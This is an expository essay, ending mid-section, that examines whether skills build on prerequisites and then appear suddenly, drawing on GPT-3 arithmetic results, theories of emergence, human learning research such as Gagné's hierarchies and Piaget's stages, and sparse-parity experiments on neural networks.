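# Prerequisite skills and sudden capabilities: does learning go through phase transitions?

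## The claim that skills build on one another and then appear suddenly

People learn arithmetic before calculus because finding a derivative takes algebra, and algebra takes addition and multiplication. In artificial intelligence, some abilities have been absent from small systems and then appeared abruptly in larger ones. One hypothesis connecting these observations is that skills form a hierarchy, and a learner that has accumulated enough of the lower skills suddenly gains a higher one, much as water turns to ice.

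The usual AI example is addition in GPT-3, a language model (a program that predicts how a text continues) from OpenAI. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Tom Brown and colleagues trained eight versions of it, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). For each kind of sum, they asked every version 2,000 questions of the form "What is 48 plus 76?", with fifty worked examples before each question, and accepted only exactly correct answers.

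| Parameters | Two-digit sums correct | Three-digit sums correct |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.0% | 0.15% |
| 350 million | 4.1% | 0.45% |
| 760 million | 3.5% | 0.3% |
| 1.3 billion | 4.5% | 0.55% |
| 2.7 billion | 8.9% | 0.75% |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9% | 0.9% |
| 13 billion | 55.5% | 8.4% |
| 175 billion | 100% | about 80% |

The three-digit column is the best known. *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* (Wei and Tay, 2022) later described performance on multi-digit addition as flat, at roughly chance level, up to 13 billion parameters. That is about right for sums of three or more digits but wrong for two-digit sums, more than half of which the 13-billion-parameter model already got correct.

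Brown and colleagues also trained no models between the two largest in the table. Each of the first seven is roughly two to three times the size of the one before, but the last is more than thirteen times the size of the seventh. The ability may have appeared suddenly somewhere in that range, or it may have improved steadily across it.

Memorised answers probably do not explain the result. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for their 2,000 three-digit addition problems and found only 17. Many of the wrong answers came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests that the model had learned part of the procedure but not all of it. Thirteen billion parameters is also not a natural threshold for addition. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) lists three newer models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that score between 98.5% and 100% on simple addition, with no special training in arithmetic. The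 paper studies how language models add, so it started with models that were already accurate.

### How a neural network learns

GPT-3 is a neural network, a mathematical function whose parameters determine how it turns inputs into outputs. The parameters start as random numbers, and nobody sets them by hand. According to a guide to emergent abilities from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), programmers specify the general procedure for learning from data, but not how the network will get its results.

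That procedure is gradient descent. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* describes it as a two-pass cycle repeated many times. In the forward pass, the network makes predictions on a batch of examples, and the gap between those predictions and the right answers is the loss, the number that training reduces. In the backward pass, an algorithm works out which direction of change in each parameter would lower the loss and moves the parameter slightly that way. Each cycle is one training step. For a language model, the right answer is the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an existing text, so the loss measures how badly the model predicts text.

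To see when a network learns a skill, researchers save copies of it during training, called checkpoints, and test each one. They may also repeat the training run with a different seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the starting parameters. If two runs differ only in their seed and only one learns the skill, the difference is due to chance. The test is usually a benchmark, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines as a standardised test on a fixed set of tasks.

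A scaling law is a regular relationship between a model's performance and its size, its data or the computation used to train it. The best-known scaling laws concern loss. Across the GPT-3 family, loss closely followed a power law, falling by about the same proportion with each tenfold increase in computation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that such laws are regularities inferred from past models and may break down beyond the range tested. Within that range they work well, which made the addition result puzzling. Across the same eight models, loss fell smoothly, while the score on three-digit addition stayed near zero and then rose sharply.

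### The argument in four premises

A skill, in what follows, is the ability to perform one definable task, such as adding two-digit numbers. A prerequisite is a skill without which a learner cannot acquire another, or can acquire it only at much greater cost. With those two terms the hypothesis becomes an argument:

1. Skills depend on prerequisites.
2. Learning systems acquire skills in that order, prerequisites first.
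3. As the components accumulate, the higher skill appears abruptly.
4. That abrupt appearance is a phase transition, a change in the overall state of the system like the freezing of water.

The analogy with ice holds only if all four claims are true. Each can be true while the next is false, but evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for the rest.

Skills could have prerequisites even if learners do not follow the order. The phrase "at much greater cost" allows for this. With enough solved examples, a pupil who is still shaky on algebra could learn, slowly, to differentiate polynomials by rote. A language model trains on text in which sums and derivatives are mixed together, so nothing in the procedure forces it to learn the prerequisites first. The GPT-3 scores hint at an order, since two-digit addition appears in smaller models than three-digit addition. But these are scores of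 finished models, so they are not direct evidence of the order in which any one model learned.

Even if models learn the prerequisites first, the higher skill could still arrive gradually. Brown and colleagues also tested whether their models could restore words whose letters had been cycled round, such as turning "lyinevitab" into "inevitably". GPT-3 processes text in chunks that average about 0.7 of a word, so the task requires some ability to break chunks into letters as well as knowledge of the word. These are plausibly component skills, although nobody measured them separately. Accuracy rose without a sudden jump, from 4.6% in the smallest model through 9.3%, 10.7%, 14.5%, 16.7%, 21.9% and 27.7% to 37.9% in the largest.

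A skill can appear suddenly without a phase transition. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) give the example of a program that does nothing useful until the programmer adds the last control loop, and then does everything it was written to do. Performance jumps, but the rest of the program is unchanged, and the system as a whole has not entered a different state.

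Even if a network did go through a true phase transition, that alone would not show that an accumulation of lower skills had caused it.

### Training steps, model size and data

A jump is a rise in measured performance that is steep compared with the change before and after it. To see one, a researcher plots performance against training steps, model size or the amount of data. People talk about "sudden capabilities" on all three axes as though they were the same thing.

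The clearest jump over training steps is called grokking. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, describes it in *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* (2022), using 2021 experiments by Power and colleagues. After 1,000 steps on a set of artificial mathematics problems, networks answered every training problem correctly but almost none of the problems held back for testing. At around 100,000 steps, their accuracy on the test problems suddenly began to rise, and by a million steps it was nearly perfect. The size of the network and the training data did not change.

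The GPT-3 jump appears as model size increases. All eight models trained on 300 billion tokens, and each row of the table is a separate network at the end of its training. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) cites work in computational linguistics that varied the training data instead. The number of parameters and the amount of computation stayed constant, and a model learned a rule of syntax once the relevant examples passed a threshold frequency in its training text.

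A sudden jump in score during training does not imply a sudden jump as models get larger, or the reverse. Suppose every model, whatever its size, learns three-digit addition in a single burst a tenth of the way through training. A plot of score against training steps then has a sharp rise, while a plot of final score against model size is a flat line near the top. Now suppose instead that every model improves steadily as it trains, but size determines how far it gets, and the final scores are 8% at 13 billion parameters and 80% at 175 billion. Only the plot against size then has a sharp rise. The GPT-3 addition scores are compatible with this second case, and equally with one in which the largest model learned to add in a short burst during training.

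Data and steps are harder to separate, because in a run that never repeats its text, each new step also brings new data. Grokking experiments separate them by reusing a fixed set of problems. The GPT-3 models also separate them, though not by design. The largest model processed 3.2 million tokens per step and the smallest half a million, so over the same 300 billion tokens the largest made roughly 94,000 updates and the smallest roughly 600,000. A plot of performance against size for these models therefore also reflects a sixfold difference in steps, with the largest model taking fewer steps than the smallest.

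Most of this literature uses "scale" to cover model size, data and computation, which do not always increase together. Wei and colleagues mostly plot performance against training computation, and leave out the amount of data because many families of models hold it fixed. They warn that no single measure captures scale. Chinchilla has a quarter of the parameters of an earlier model, Gopher, but used about the same computation. On 14 tasks where GPT-3 and another large model, LaMDA, performed close to chance, a version of Google's PaLM with 62 billion parameters did better than chance, though it is less than half the size of either. Better training data or differences in design may be the reason, but Wei and colleagues could not say which, since testing every difference would have cost too much.

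### What "emergence" means

Much of the vocabulary for sudden abilities comes from that same paper. Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent when larger models have it, smaller models lack it, and nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On a graph, performance stays near chance up to some critical scale and then climbs well above chance. They also call this change a phase transition, a term they take from a 1987 paper by Huberman and Hogg. They use it much more loosely than physicists do, to mean a dramatic change in overall behaviour that nobody would have foreseen from smaller systems.

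Taken literally, the one-line definition covers too much. CSET points out that it mentions neither suddenness nor unpredictability, although the paper's claims rest on both. A professional basketball player has abilities that he lacked at the age of five, and by the bare wording those abilities would count as emergent, even if years of small improvements produced them. (Whether the jumps in language models are themselves small improvements that all-or-nothing scoring has disguised is a separate dispute.)

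Steinhardt, from whom Wei and colleagues adapted their general notion of emergence, uses "emergence" for any qualitative change that comes from a quantitative increase, whether sharp, as with uranium, or gradual, as with specialisation. He keeps "phase transition" for the sharp changes. The 2022 paper conflates the two terms, which builds premise 4 into the description of premise 3 before anyone has argued for it.

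Steinhardt, like Wei and colleagues, traces the idea to the physicist Philip Anderson's essay *More Is Different* (1972), which uses it in yet another sense. Anderson accepted that all ordinary matter obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that a scientist could start from those laws and reconstruct the world, because at each level of complexity new properties appear that need their own concepts. In his best example, superconductivity, physicists had every law they needed thirty years before they managed to explain it. He also discusses sharp phase transitions, but ties them to the limit of infinitely large systems. An atomic nucleus has too few particles to do more than approach this behaviour.

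Krakauer and colleagues write from this older tradition. They say a system shows emergence when a new and much shorter description of it becomes possible, one that still predicts what the system will do while ignoring most of the detail. Fluid dynamics is such a description because it uses bulk quantities like mass and pressure instead of the position and momentum of every molecule. Emergence in this sense doesn't have to be abrupt, so a system can fit either sense of the word without fitting the other. A fluid is emergent in this older sense without any sudden change, while the program that was missing its last loop shows only the sudden jump.

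CSET considers everything a language model does emergent in the older sense, since people design only the simple structure of the network and its training algorithm. Krakauer and colleagues use a stricter standard. Training adjusts every component of a network individually, using an enormous body of human text, and they would not call an ability emergent if extensive training has in effect programmed it in. Their standard seems more useful here, because if the word applies to every ability, we can't use it to distinguish the ones that arrived by some special route.

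They also have two objections to the comparison with freezing water. First, temperature is a single quantity, whereas "scale" combines billions of interdependent parameters, a vast body of text, or both. Second, nobody has shown that the abilities of language models come in distinct phases at all. A benchmark score measures only outward behaviour, so it cannot settle the second point, and they ask for evidence that the network has reorganised internally. They cite a possible example, a study in which a model's test loss dropped sharply at the same time as the model acquired a new internal representation of syntax.

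## Prerequisites and sudden stages in human learning

The hypothesis is based on how people learn: they study arithmetic before calculus, for example. Whether this order is necessary depends on what "prerequisite" means, and teachers use the word in at least three senses.

A logical prerequisite appears in the definition of the thing to be learned. The derivative of a function is the limit of a ratio, so nobody can fully understand the definition without understanding ratios. A psychological prerequisite is a skill without which learners fail, whether or not the definition mentions it. The definition of a derivative doesn't mention expanding brackets, but a student who can't expand (x + h)² will get stuck when she tries to derive the slope of x² from that definition. A conventional prerequisite is one only because the syllabus puts it first. American high schools usually teach a year of geometry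 between two years of algebra, while many other countries teach both subjects side by side.

One concept can be a logical prerequisite of another without being needed to learn to use it. The modern definition of the derivative depends on limits, but Newton and Leibniz were differentiating functions in the seventeenth century, long before mathematicians rigorously defined limits in the nineteenth.

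A student can understand derivatives but be weak at long division. She needs to know what division is, because the definition of a derivative involves dividing one quantity by another, but neither the definition nor differentiating x³ requires the written procedure for dividing 7,412 by 17. Long division comes before calculus on her syllabus, but for her it was neither a logical prerequisite nor, apparently, a psychological one. It may still be a psychological prerequisite for dividing polynomials, which she will need for some integrals. "Arithmetic before calculus" therefore combines many claims about particular skills, some of which are false.

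Premise 1 of the argument requires the psychological sense of "prerequisite," which includes cases where a learner without the lower skill succeeds but with much more difficulty. Whether one skill is a prerequisite for another is an empirical question in this sense, but not in the logical sense.

### Testing a hierarchy of skills

Robert Gagné, an American educational psychologist, developed learning hierarchies in the 1960s to find psychological prerequisites. He started from a target skill and asked what a learner must be able to do before instruction in it could work. He then asked the same question about each of those prerequisite skills, until he reached skills that every learner in the group already had. A hierarchy for subtraction might run from borrowing across several columns down to subtracting single-digit numbers.

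A skill hierarchy is only a guess until someone tests it. In 1961 Gagné and his colleague Paradise gave learners a programme of instruction and then immediately tested them on every skill in the hierarchy. For a skill and its prerequisite, a learner can pass both, fail both, pass only the prerequisite or pass only the higher skill. Only the last outcome counts against the hierarchy, as when a student can differentiate but can't do long division.

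A few exceptions don't refute a hierarchy, because a learner may slip on an easy question or guess a hard one correctly. She may also have forgotten the lower skill after using it to learn the higher one. So researchers needed a way to judge how many exceptions were too many. Gagné's index was the number of learners who passed both skills or failed both, divided by that number plus the number of exceptions.

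Phillips and Kane, in *On Validating Learning Hierarchies*, found a serious weakness in this index. They built a hierarchy for whole-number addition and tested 111 children in grades 3 to 6 on it. They also scrambled the order of the skills and repeated the analysis. The index averaged 0.97 for the logical order and 0.96 for the random one, so both orders counted as valid by this measure.

For example, suppose that out of 100 children, 70 pass both of two skills, 20 fail both, 8 pass only the lower and 2 pass only the higher. The index is 90 out of 92, or 98%. Reversing the hierarchy only lowers it to 90 out of 98, or 92%. The index stays high because most of the children pass both skills or fail both, and these children raise it whichever order the skills are in.

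Richard White, an Australian education researcher, reviewed the field in 1973 and found many of the studies too weak to settle the question. They had small samples, described the skills vaguely, and often tested a whole skill with a single question. Some researchers tested learners only at the end of a long programme, which left time for forgetting, and some gave no instruction at all. Better studies followed quickly, and in *Past and future research on learning hierarchies* (1974), White and Gagné wrote that research into whether hierarchies were valid was "virtually at an end", because recent evidence had supported them.

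That verdict came partly from Gagné, who had proposed the theory and was by then defending a narrower version of it. He had first written of hierarchies of "knowledge", but later restricted them to intellectual skills, such as carrying out a calculation, and excluded facts and attitudes. Even with better data, counting exceptions cannot show that a lower skill helps people learn a higher one. Nearly everyone who can differentiate can also tie their shoelaces, but tying shoelaces is not a prerequisite for calculus. To show that a lower skill helps, a researcher has to teach it to some learners and not others, and then see who learns the higher skill more easily.

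### Mapping what a student can know

Gagné's hierarchies put skills in order. Knowledge space theory, which the mathematicians Jean-Paul Doignon and Jean-Claude Falmagne introduced in 1985, instead lists every combination of skills that a student could realistically have. Their book *Knowledge Spaces and Learning Spaces* (2015) calls each combination a knowledge state and illustrates the idea with four unnamed items, a to d. To make these concrete, let a be adding whole numbers, b multiplying them, c expanding brackets such as (x + 2)(x + 3), and d plotting a point on a graph. Suppose multiplying requires adding, expanding brackets requires both, and plotting requires none of the others.

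Four skills have sixteen possible combinations. The prerequisites allow only eight:

| Cannot plot points | Can plot points |
|---|---|
| No skills | Plotting |
| Adding | Adding, plotting |
| Adding, multiplying | Adding, multiplying, plotting |
| Adding, multiplying, expanding brackets | All four |

A student who can add and plot is ready to learn to multiply but not to expand brackets. Four skills can be ordered in 24 ways, but only four of those orders are possible here, because students must learn to add, multiply and expand brackets in that sequence, while they can learn to plot at any point.

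In another of their four-item examples, a student can learn d after a and b, or after a and c, but not after a alone. She needs either b or c, but neither one is strictly necessary, and a simple ordering cannot represent this. Real subjects probably contain many such alternatives. For example, a student might come to understand pairs of simultaneous equations through graphs or through substitution. Someone testing for exceptions one pair of skills at a time would conclude that neither route mattered.

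Doignon and Falmagne also impose two conditions. A student must be able to get from any state to any state that contains it by learning one item at a time, and learning more must never make a new item unlearnable. The first condition, which they call "learning smoothness", means that students never have to learn several skills at once. It doesn't specify whether they learn each skill gradually or suddenly.

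The approach works on a large scale. Doignon and Falmagne show a structure for ten real items from beginning algebra with 34 states, out of 1,024 conceivable combinations of items. The full subject can have as many as 650 items and many millions of states, but ALEKS, a tutoring system that applies the theory and that millions of students have used, can identify a student's state in 25 to 35 questions.

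This is good evidence that skills in school mathematics come in predictable combinations. It is weaker evidence that some skills are psychological prerequisites for others, because the designers build these structures partly from the answers of students whose schools had already taught the material in a particular order. *Learning Sequences* (2008), which describes how ALEKS represents its states, predicts that students from different countries will have different typical states because their educational systems differ. Some of the structure must therefore reflect teaching conventions.

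### Piaget's stages and the mathematics of sudden change

The best-known theory of sudden change in human thinking comes from the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who divided childhood into four stages. Until about two, infants learn through their senses and movements. From about two to seven, children use words and images but reason poorly about how things change. From about seven to eleven, they reason logically about concrete objects, and after that about abstract possibilities. Piaget thought each new stage reorganises a child's thinking, which brings his theory close to premise 4.

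His standard example is conservation. An experimenter pours water from one of two identical glasses into a narrower one and asks a child whether the amount is still the same. Younger children usually say the glass with the higher water level has more. Older children understand that pouring changes the shape of the water but not the amount.

Piaget's stages had lost much of their influence by the 1990s, partly because nobody had agreed on what would count as a sudden transition. Van der Maas and Molenaar, in *Stagewise cognitive development* (1992), took their criteria from catastrophe theory, a branch of mathematics that deals with sudden changes in behaviour under smoothly changing conditions. They used a model known as the cusp. In it, some behaviour X depends on two conditions, a and b, and settles where

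X³ − aX − b = 0.

If a is zero or negative, there is one solution for each value of b, and X changes continuously with b. If a is positive, there is a range of b with three solutions, of which the outer two are stable and the middle one is unstable. If a = 3 and b rises slowly from a low value, X follows the lower stable solution until b reaches 2. That solution disappears there, at X = −1, and X jumps to 2. If b then falls, X stays high until b reaches −2, where it drops. This difference between the values of b at which X jumps up and down is called hysteresis.

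The model predicts several observable signs, or "catastrophe flags". Individual learners' performance should jump, and scores across a group should be bimodal, with two clusters and few people in between. Behaviour should become erratic near the transition. Slowly raising and then lowering the condition that drives the transition should produce hysteresis, where learners switch up at a different point from where they switch back. Hysteresis is stronger evidence for the model than jumps or clusters, because a smooth but fast improvement can also produce those, while hysteresis is much harder to explain without two stable states.

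Van der Maas and Molenaar (1995), in *Catastrophe analysis of discontinuous development*, looked for a sudden jump in children's performance on a conservation test. In four classes at one school, 101 children aged six to ten took the test on a classroom computer eleven times over seven months. Some questions showed equal amounts of water at different heights and others showed different amounts at the same height, so a child who looked only at height would get both kinds wrong.

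During the study, 31 children used both the height rule and the correct rule. For 24 of them, the score rose sharply between two consecutive sessions, within about three weeks. One child switched during a pause of about thirty seconds in a session. The remaining 70 children showed no significant change.

The scores of the 24 children are the best evidence here for premise 3 in people, but they do not establish a catastrophe. Van der Maas and Molenaar lined up the scores at the point where each child's score jumped, and a step fitted the combined data far better than a straight line. This is expected, because they had selected those children for a sharp rise. They also concede that the sessions may have been too far apart to tell a discontinuity from a rapid, continuous improvement.

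Some children also made an intermediate error, answering "equal" to every question even when the amounts differed. Of the 27 times this happened, 15 came from the 31 children in transition, and seven of those children did it just before they began to answer correctly. They may have discovered that pouring preserves equality and then applied the idea too widely.

To test for hysteresis, an experimenter rolled a ball of clay into a sausage 10, then 20, 40 and 80 centimetres long, then shortened it through the same lengths, asking each time whether the weight had changed. If a child's belief has two stable states, it should switch at a different length when the clay is being lengthened than when it is being shortened. Of 65 children, 43 answered everything correctly, and only a few of the others showed anything like the expected pattern. Van der Maas and Molenaar called the result inconclusive.

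### The balance scale

A later experiment got clearer results with a different task, in which children see a balance scale with weights on both sides and predict which side will fall. Younger children typically compare only the number of weights (Rule I). Older ones also compare the distances from the centre, at first only when the weights are equal (Rule II). In *Evidence for the Phase transition from rule I to rule II* (2001), Jansen and van der Maas tested 314 children aged six to ten, then another 302 with an adapted version. They reported finding four of the five signs they looked for, including hysteresis, and concluded that the change of rule was discontinuous.

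The researchers tested for hysteresis by giving each child a series of problems with equal weights, in which the difference in distance grew and then shrank. In the first experiment, 26 children began taking distance into account as the difference grew and continued to do so as it shrank. Another seven switched back, but at a smaller difference than where they had started, which is the hysteresis pattern. In a control series, where only the shade of the weights changed, no child showed hysteresis but nine still showed a sudden jump. The jumps are therefore weaker evidence than they look, and the case for hysteresis rests on about 2% of the children.

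Schapiro and McClelland, in *A connectionist model of a continuous developmental transition in the balance scale task* (2009), showed that gradual learning could produce most of the same results. They trained a small neural network on balance problems, with no rules built in. A basic version produced two clusters of scores, but jumps and hysteresis appeared only after they added random noise and let the network shift its attention between weight and distance during the test, depending on its previous answers. The improved version showed hysteresis in about 2% of test sessions and sudden jumps in about 5%, compared with 2% and 8% for the children.

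They also re-examined the children's scores before and after the hysteresis test. A child who used Rule I would score 1, and a child who used Rule II would score 4. Of the children who started at 1 and improved, 57% finished at 2 or 3, which is hard to explain if they switched from one rule to the other. A few children, however, made larger jumps than the network ever did.

The simulation undermines the inference that these signs show a sudden change in what a child knows, but it doesn't rule out two stable states. The attention mechanism pushes the network towards more definite versions of the answers it has just given, and this feedback can itself create two stable states. The network's knowledge would then grow gradually, even though its behaviour in a single test jumped.

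Van der Maas himself accepts that a plot of scores over time cannot show whether a change in learning is continuous or discontinuous. In his textbook *Complex systems research in Psychology* (2024), he explains that someone would have to freeze the conditions halfway through the change to tell. If the change were continuous, the learner would stay at the intermediate level, but if it were discontinuous, the learner would keep moving until reaching a stable state. He also reports that he has often looked for separate clusters in measures of arithmetic learning and "never found anything convincing", which made him rethink his hypothesis. This matters more to the analogy than any finding about water glasses, because the analogy starts from arithmetic.

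### Several strategies at once

The psychologist Robert Siegler argues instead that children have several strategies at any one time and gradually change how often they use each. His evidence comes largely from addition. For fifteen years, researchers had believed that first and second graders add by counting up from the larger number, so that 3 + 6 becomes "6, 7, 8, 9". The time children took to answer fitted this "min strategy" well. In *Transitions in Strategy Choices*, Siegler asked children after each problem how they had solved it, and they reported using the min strategy on only 36% of trials. Most used at least three approaches, but pooling all the trials had made it look as if they used only one.

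Siegler and Eric Jenkins then watched children discover the strategy. They found four- and five-year-olds who showed no sign of knowing it, and gave them seven addition problems a day for about thirty sessions. Seven of the nine children discovered it, some in the first five sessions and others after the twenty-fifth. A few did not notice their discovery, and told the experimenter that they had counted from one when they had audibly started from the larger number.

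Discovery is sudden in the narrow sense that it happens on a particular trial. When the researchers introduced sums such as 24 + 3, which are tedious to count from one, use of the min strategy rose within two sessions from 15% to 65% of the trials that involved counting. The immediate cause of this jump was the change in the problems.

Siegler calls the general pattern "overlapping waves". In Science News' *Learning in Waves*, he argues that the familiar staircase of development is an illusion created by discarding the variation in each child's behaviour. *Microgenetic patterns of children's multiplication learning* (2012) modelled the waves statistically and found the same pattern in multiplication. Alibali describes a consistent finding, across several theories and subjects, that behaviour is especially variable while understanding is changing. This finding does not favour Siegler over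 van der Maas and Molenaar, because erratic behaviour near a transition is also one of the catastrophe flags.

### What averages hide

Averages can also make learning look more gradual than it is. Suppose ten rats each switch, in a single trial, from never responding to a signal to always responding. One switches on trial 10, another on trial 20, and so on up to trial 100. The group average rises steadily over ninety trials, although no rat improved gradually.

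In 2004 the psychologists Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam examined individual records from pigeons, rabbits, rats and mice in several standard learning experiments, including conditioning and mazes. They reported that individual animals typically went from untrained performance to near the trained level abruptly, often in what looked like one step. Because the animals did this at different times, the group curves rose gradually, so a smooth group curve is no evidence that any individual learned smoothly.

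Individual learning curves are not always steps, though. Harris fitted curves to the trial-by-trial responses of individual rats learning to approach a food dispenser. Many rats began responding late, but their responding then increased relatively gradually. He could explain this equally well by assuming that the strength of association grew smoothly from the first trial but had no visible effect until it crossed a threshold. On that account, even a rat that starts responding suddenly may have been learning since the first trial.

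### How far the analogy holds for people

The evidence for prerequisites is fairly strong for narrow, precisely specified skills. It is much weaker for whole subjects, where a learner can often take another route or manage without a particular skill. The conservation study gives the best evidence for sudden improvement, because it followed individual children and so avoided the averaging problem. But four- to six-year-olds score below chance on conservation tests because they consistently apply a wrong rule. Their sudden improvement comes from abandoning that rule, which is different from completing a set of prerequisite skills.

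The evidence is weakest for the claim that accumulating prerequisite skills causes the sudden jump. Van der Maas and Molenaar's model treats growing cognitive capacity as one of the two conditions that drive the jump, but they acknowledged that they had no evidence for that choice, and they did not track component skills as they developed. To test the hypothesis in people, a researcher would have to measure the lower skills repeatedly in the same learners, teach more of those skills to some learners than to others, and see whether the higher skill appears suddenly once enough of them are in place. None of these experiments did that.

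## How learning the parts first can make the whole learnable

Researchers can quickly teach the lower skills to some small neural networks and not to others. In the clearest example so far, a training run usually took between five minutes and an hour.

Most of this research uses an artificial task called sparse parity, because experimenters need a skill whose parts they know exactly. They don't have that knowledge for calculus or for most of what language models do.

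### A task with no partial credit

The learner gets a string of random bits and has to say whether the number of ones in a few of the positions is odd or even, but isn't told which positions matter. Suppose the string has six bits and positions 1, 3 and 4 matter. In 101101 those positions hold three ones, so the answer is "odd". In 100101 they hold two, so the answer is "even".

Suppose a learner has found positions 1 and 3 but not position 4, and answers from the two it has. It is right only when bit 4 is 0. Bit 4 is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the learner is right half the time, the same as if it had found nothing. Including a position that doesn't matter also reduces accuracy to half. More generally, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) state in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that the parity of a guessed set of positions has zero correlation with the right answer unless the set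 is exactly right.

There are 19,600 possible sets of three positions out of 50, and about 489 trillion sets of 16 out of 64. A few dozen examples often contain enough information to single out the correct set, and if the labels contain no errors, a computer can find it quickly by solving simultaneous equations. Gradient descent instead works from averages over examples, and any method that relies on noisy averages needs on the order of dᵏ measurements to find k positions among d.

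Neural networks can solve small versions of this problem. Barak and colleagues trained fifteen kinds of network on strings of 10, 20 and 30 bits with two, three or four hidden positions. With a suitable learning rate, every kind solved every version in at least 5 of 25 runs. For most of them, the error stayed flat for a long time and then fell fast, although the network was making progress internally during the flat stretch. In two kinds, both wide networks with an unusual activation (the function each neuron applies to its input), the error fell steadily from the start, so the flat stretch depends on the network as well as the task.

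Each of these networks was learning one undivided task, with no easier tasks in the training data, so abrupt learning can happen without simpler skills to build on.

### Four parts and a whole

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, used parity to test prerequisites directly. They started from multitask sparse parity, an earlier version that puts several parity tasks into one dataset. Each task has its own hidden positions, and "control bits" at the front of the string show which task to do. Exactly one control bit is on at a time, so the tasks are independent.

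Their compositional version allows several control bits to be on at once, and the answer is then the parity of all the positions belonging to the selected tasks. Suppose task A uses positions 1 and 4, task B uses positions 2 and 6, and the string is 110100. Task A's positions contain two ones, so its answer is even, and task B's contain one, so its answer is odd. With both control bits on, the answer depends on all four positions, which contain three ones, so it is odd. A network that can already do A and B only has to combine their answers instead of searching for all four positions, because an even number plus an odd number is always odd.

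The main experiment had 64 task bits and four atomic tasks, each using its own four bits. The composite task was the parity of all 16 of those bits. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks, differing only in their seeds, on the atomic tasks and the composite in equal proportion, and another 40 on the composite alone.

| Training data | Networks that learned the composite within 2 billion examples |
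|---|---|
| Four atomic tasks and the composite | 27 of 40 |
| Composite only | 0 of 40 |

When the networks trained on all the tasks, they learned the atomic ones before the composite one. Those that succeeded typically did so within 200 million examples, a tenth of the limit.

The composite-only networks failed despite seeing five times as many composite examples as the networks trained on all five tasks. Each batch in the mixed training had 10,000 examples, 2,000 from each task, while each batch in the composite-only training had just the 2,000 composite ones. By the two-billion-example limit, the composite-only networks had therefore made a million updates, compared with 200,000 for the others.

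This is strong evidence for premise 1, at least for this task. A prerequisite, as defined earlier, only has to make the higher skill learnable with much less training, and the atomic tasks clearly did that. Networks might still have learned the composite without them in a longer run, and 13 of the 40 networks that trained on them failed to learn it.

Michaud and colleagues suggest that the network computes the four atomic parities in its first hidden layer and then computes the parity of those results in the second. If so, it solves several four-bit problems instead of having to find 16 positions at once.

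This predicts that depth should help, and it does. The 27 successes came from networks with two hidden layers of 128 neurons. With one hidden layer of the same width, 19 of 40 networks learned the composite, and they took much longer. The shallow networks also had fewer parameters, so Michaud and colleagues widened the single layer to 361 neurons, giving it 25,633 parameters against the deeper network's 25,602. Only 16 of 40 of these wider networks learned the composite. The difference in speed is better evidence than the difference in success counts, which is modest for 40 runs.

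The shallow networks are also a problem for the explanation, because they have no second hidden layer in which to combine the atomic answers, yet many learned the composite when the atomic tasks were present. Michaud and colleagues concluded that part of the benefit must come from something other than reusing early results in later layers. For example, the atomic tasks may help the networks identify which 16 of the 64 positions matter.

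They also call the task "fairly contrived" and say it is unclear whether real tasks show effects this strong. Parity is close to the worst case, because knowing part of the answer doesn't help. In many areas, a specialised model learns well from specialised data. Their example is self-driving cars, which don't need training on a broad collection of text.

### When the whole comes first

Even in parity tasks, networks don't always learn the parts first. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) built a hierarchy in which each higher task combines a lower task with a new parity of its own. They changed only how often each kind of question appeared. When higher tasks were 1.1 times as frequent as lower ones, the networks learned the lower tasks first. When they were five times as frequent, the networks learned most of the higher tasks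 first, apparently without using the lower ones.

Minniti and colleagues explain the order with a simple approximation. The time needed to learn a computation is proportional to

κ / p,

where p is the share of examples that require the computation and κ is how hard it is to learn given what the network can already do. Learning a part lowers κ for the whole. But suppose the whole is four times as hard as the part when learned directly, and comes up five times as often. Its ratio is then 4/5, against 1 for the part, so the whole comes first.

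*Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports a similar difference in how transformers, the type of network behind most language models, learn a composite task. The models had to work out each task from examples in their input. When the input had few examples of the subtasks and many of the composite task, the models learned to solve the composite task from its own examples before they had learned the subtasks. When the input had many subtask examples and few composite ones, performance on the composite task rose quickly only after the models had learned the subtasks. Intermediate results were also much easier to detect inside the models given many subtask examples.

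So whether premise 2 holds depends on the mixture of training data, even when the skills are the same. Learning the parts first is faster only if the parts are common enough in the data or the whole is hard enough to learn directly.

### Staircases and leaps

The parity experiments show that learning the parts first can help, and theorists have tried to work out how much. They write 0 as +1 and 1 as −1, so that multiplying bits gives their parity. The product is negative exactly when an odd number of the bits are −1. The parity of the first three bits is then x₁x₂x₃.

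Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compare that function with another one:

x₁x₂x₃ and x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃.

Both functions depend on the same three of the d input bits, and the learner isn't told which three. A linear method, which can only reweight a fixed set of features, needs on the order of d³ examples to learn either function. A neural network learns the second far more easily than the first, and working through the second function's values shows why.

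| First two bits | Output if x₃ is +1 | Output if x₃ is −1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ both +1 | 3 | 1 |
| x₁ is +1, x₂ is −1 | −1 | 1 |
| x₁ is −1, x₂ is +1 | −3 | −1 |
| x₁ and x₂ both −1 | 1 | −1 |

The output averages 1 when x₁ is +1 and −1 when x₁ is −1, so a learner can find x₁ by looking at averages. It cannot find x₂ that way at first, because the output averages 0 for both values of x₂. But among the rows where x₁ is +1, the output averages 2 when x₂ is +1 and 0 when x₂ is −1, so a learner that takes x₁ into account can find x₂. It can detect x₃ only after it also takes x₂ into account, so each bit is a prerequisite for detecting the next. If the output were x₁x₂x₃ alone, all the averages would be zero until the learner had two of the three bits, so it could not use averages to find a first bit.

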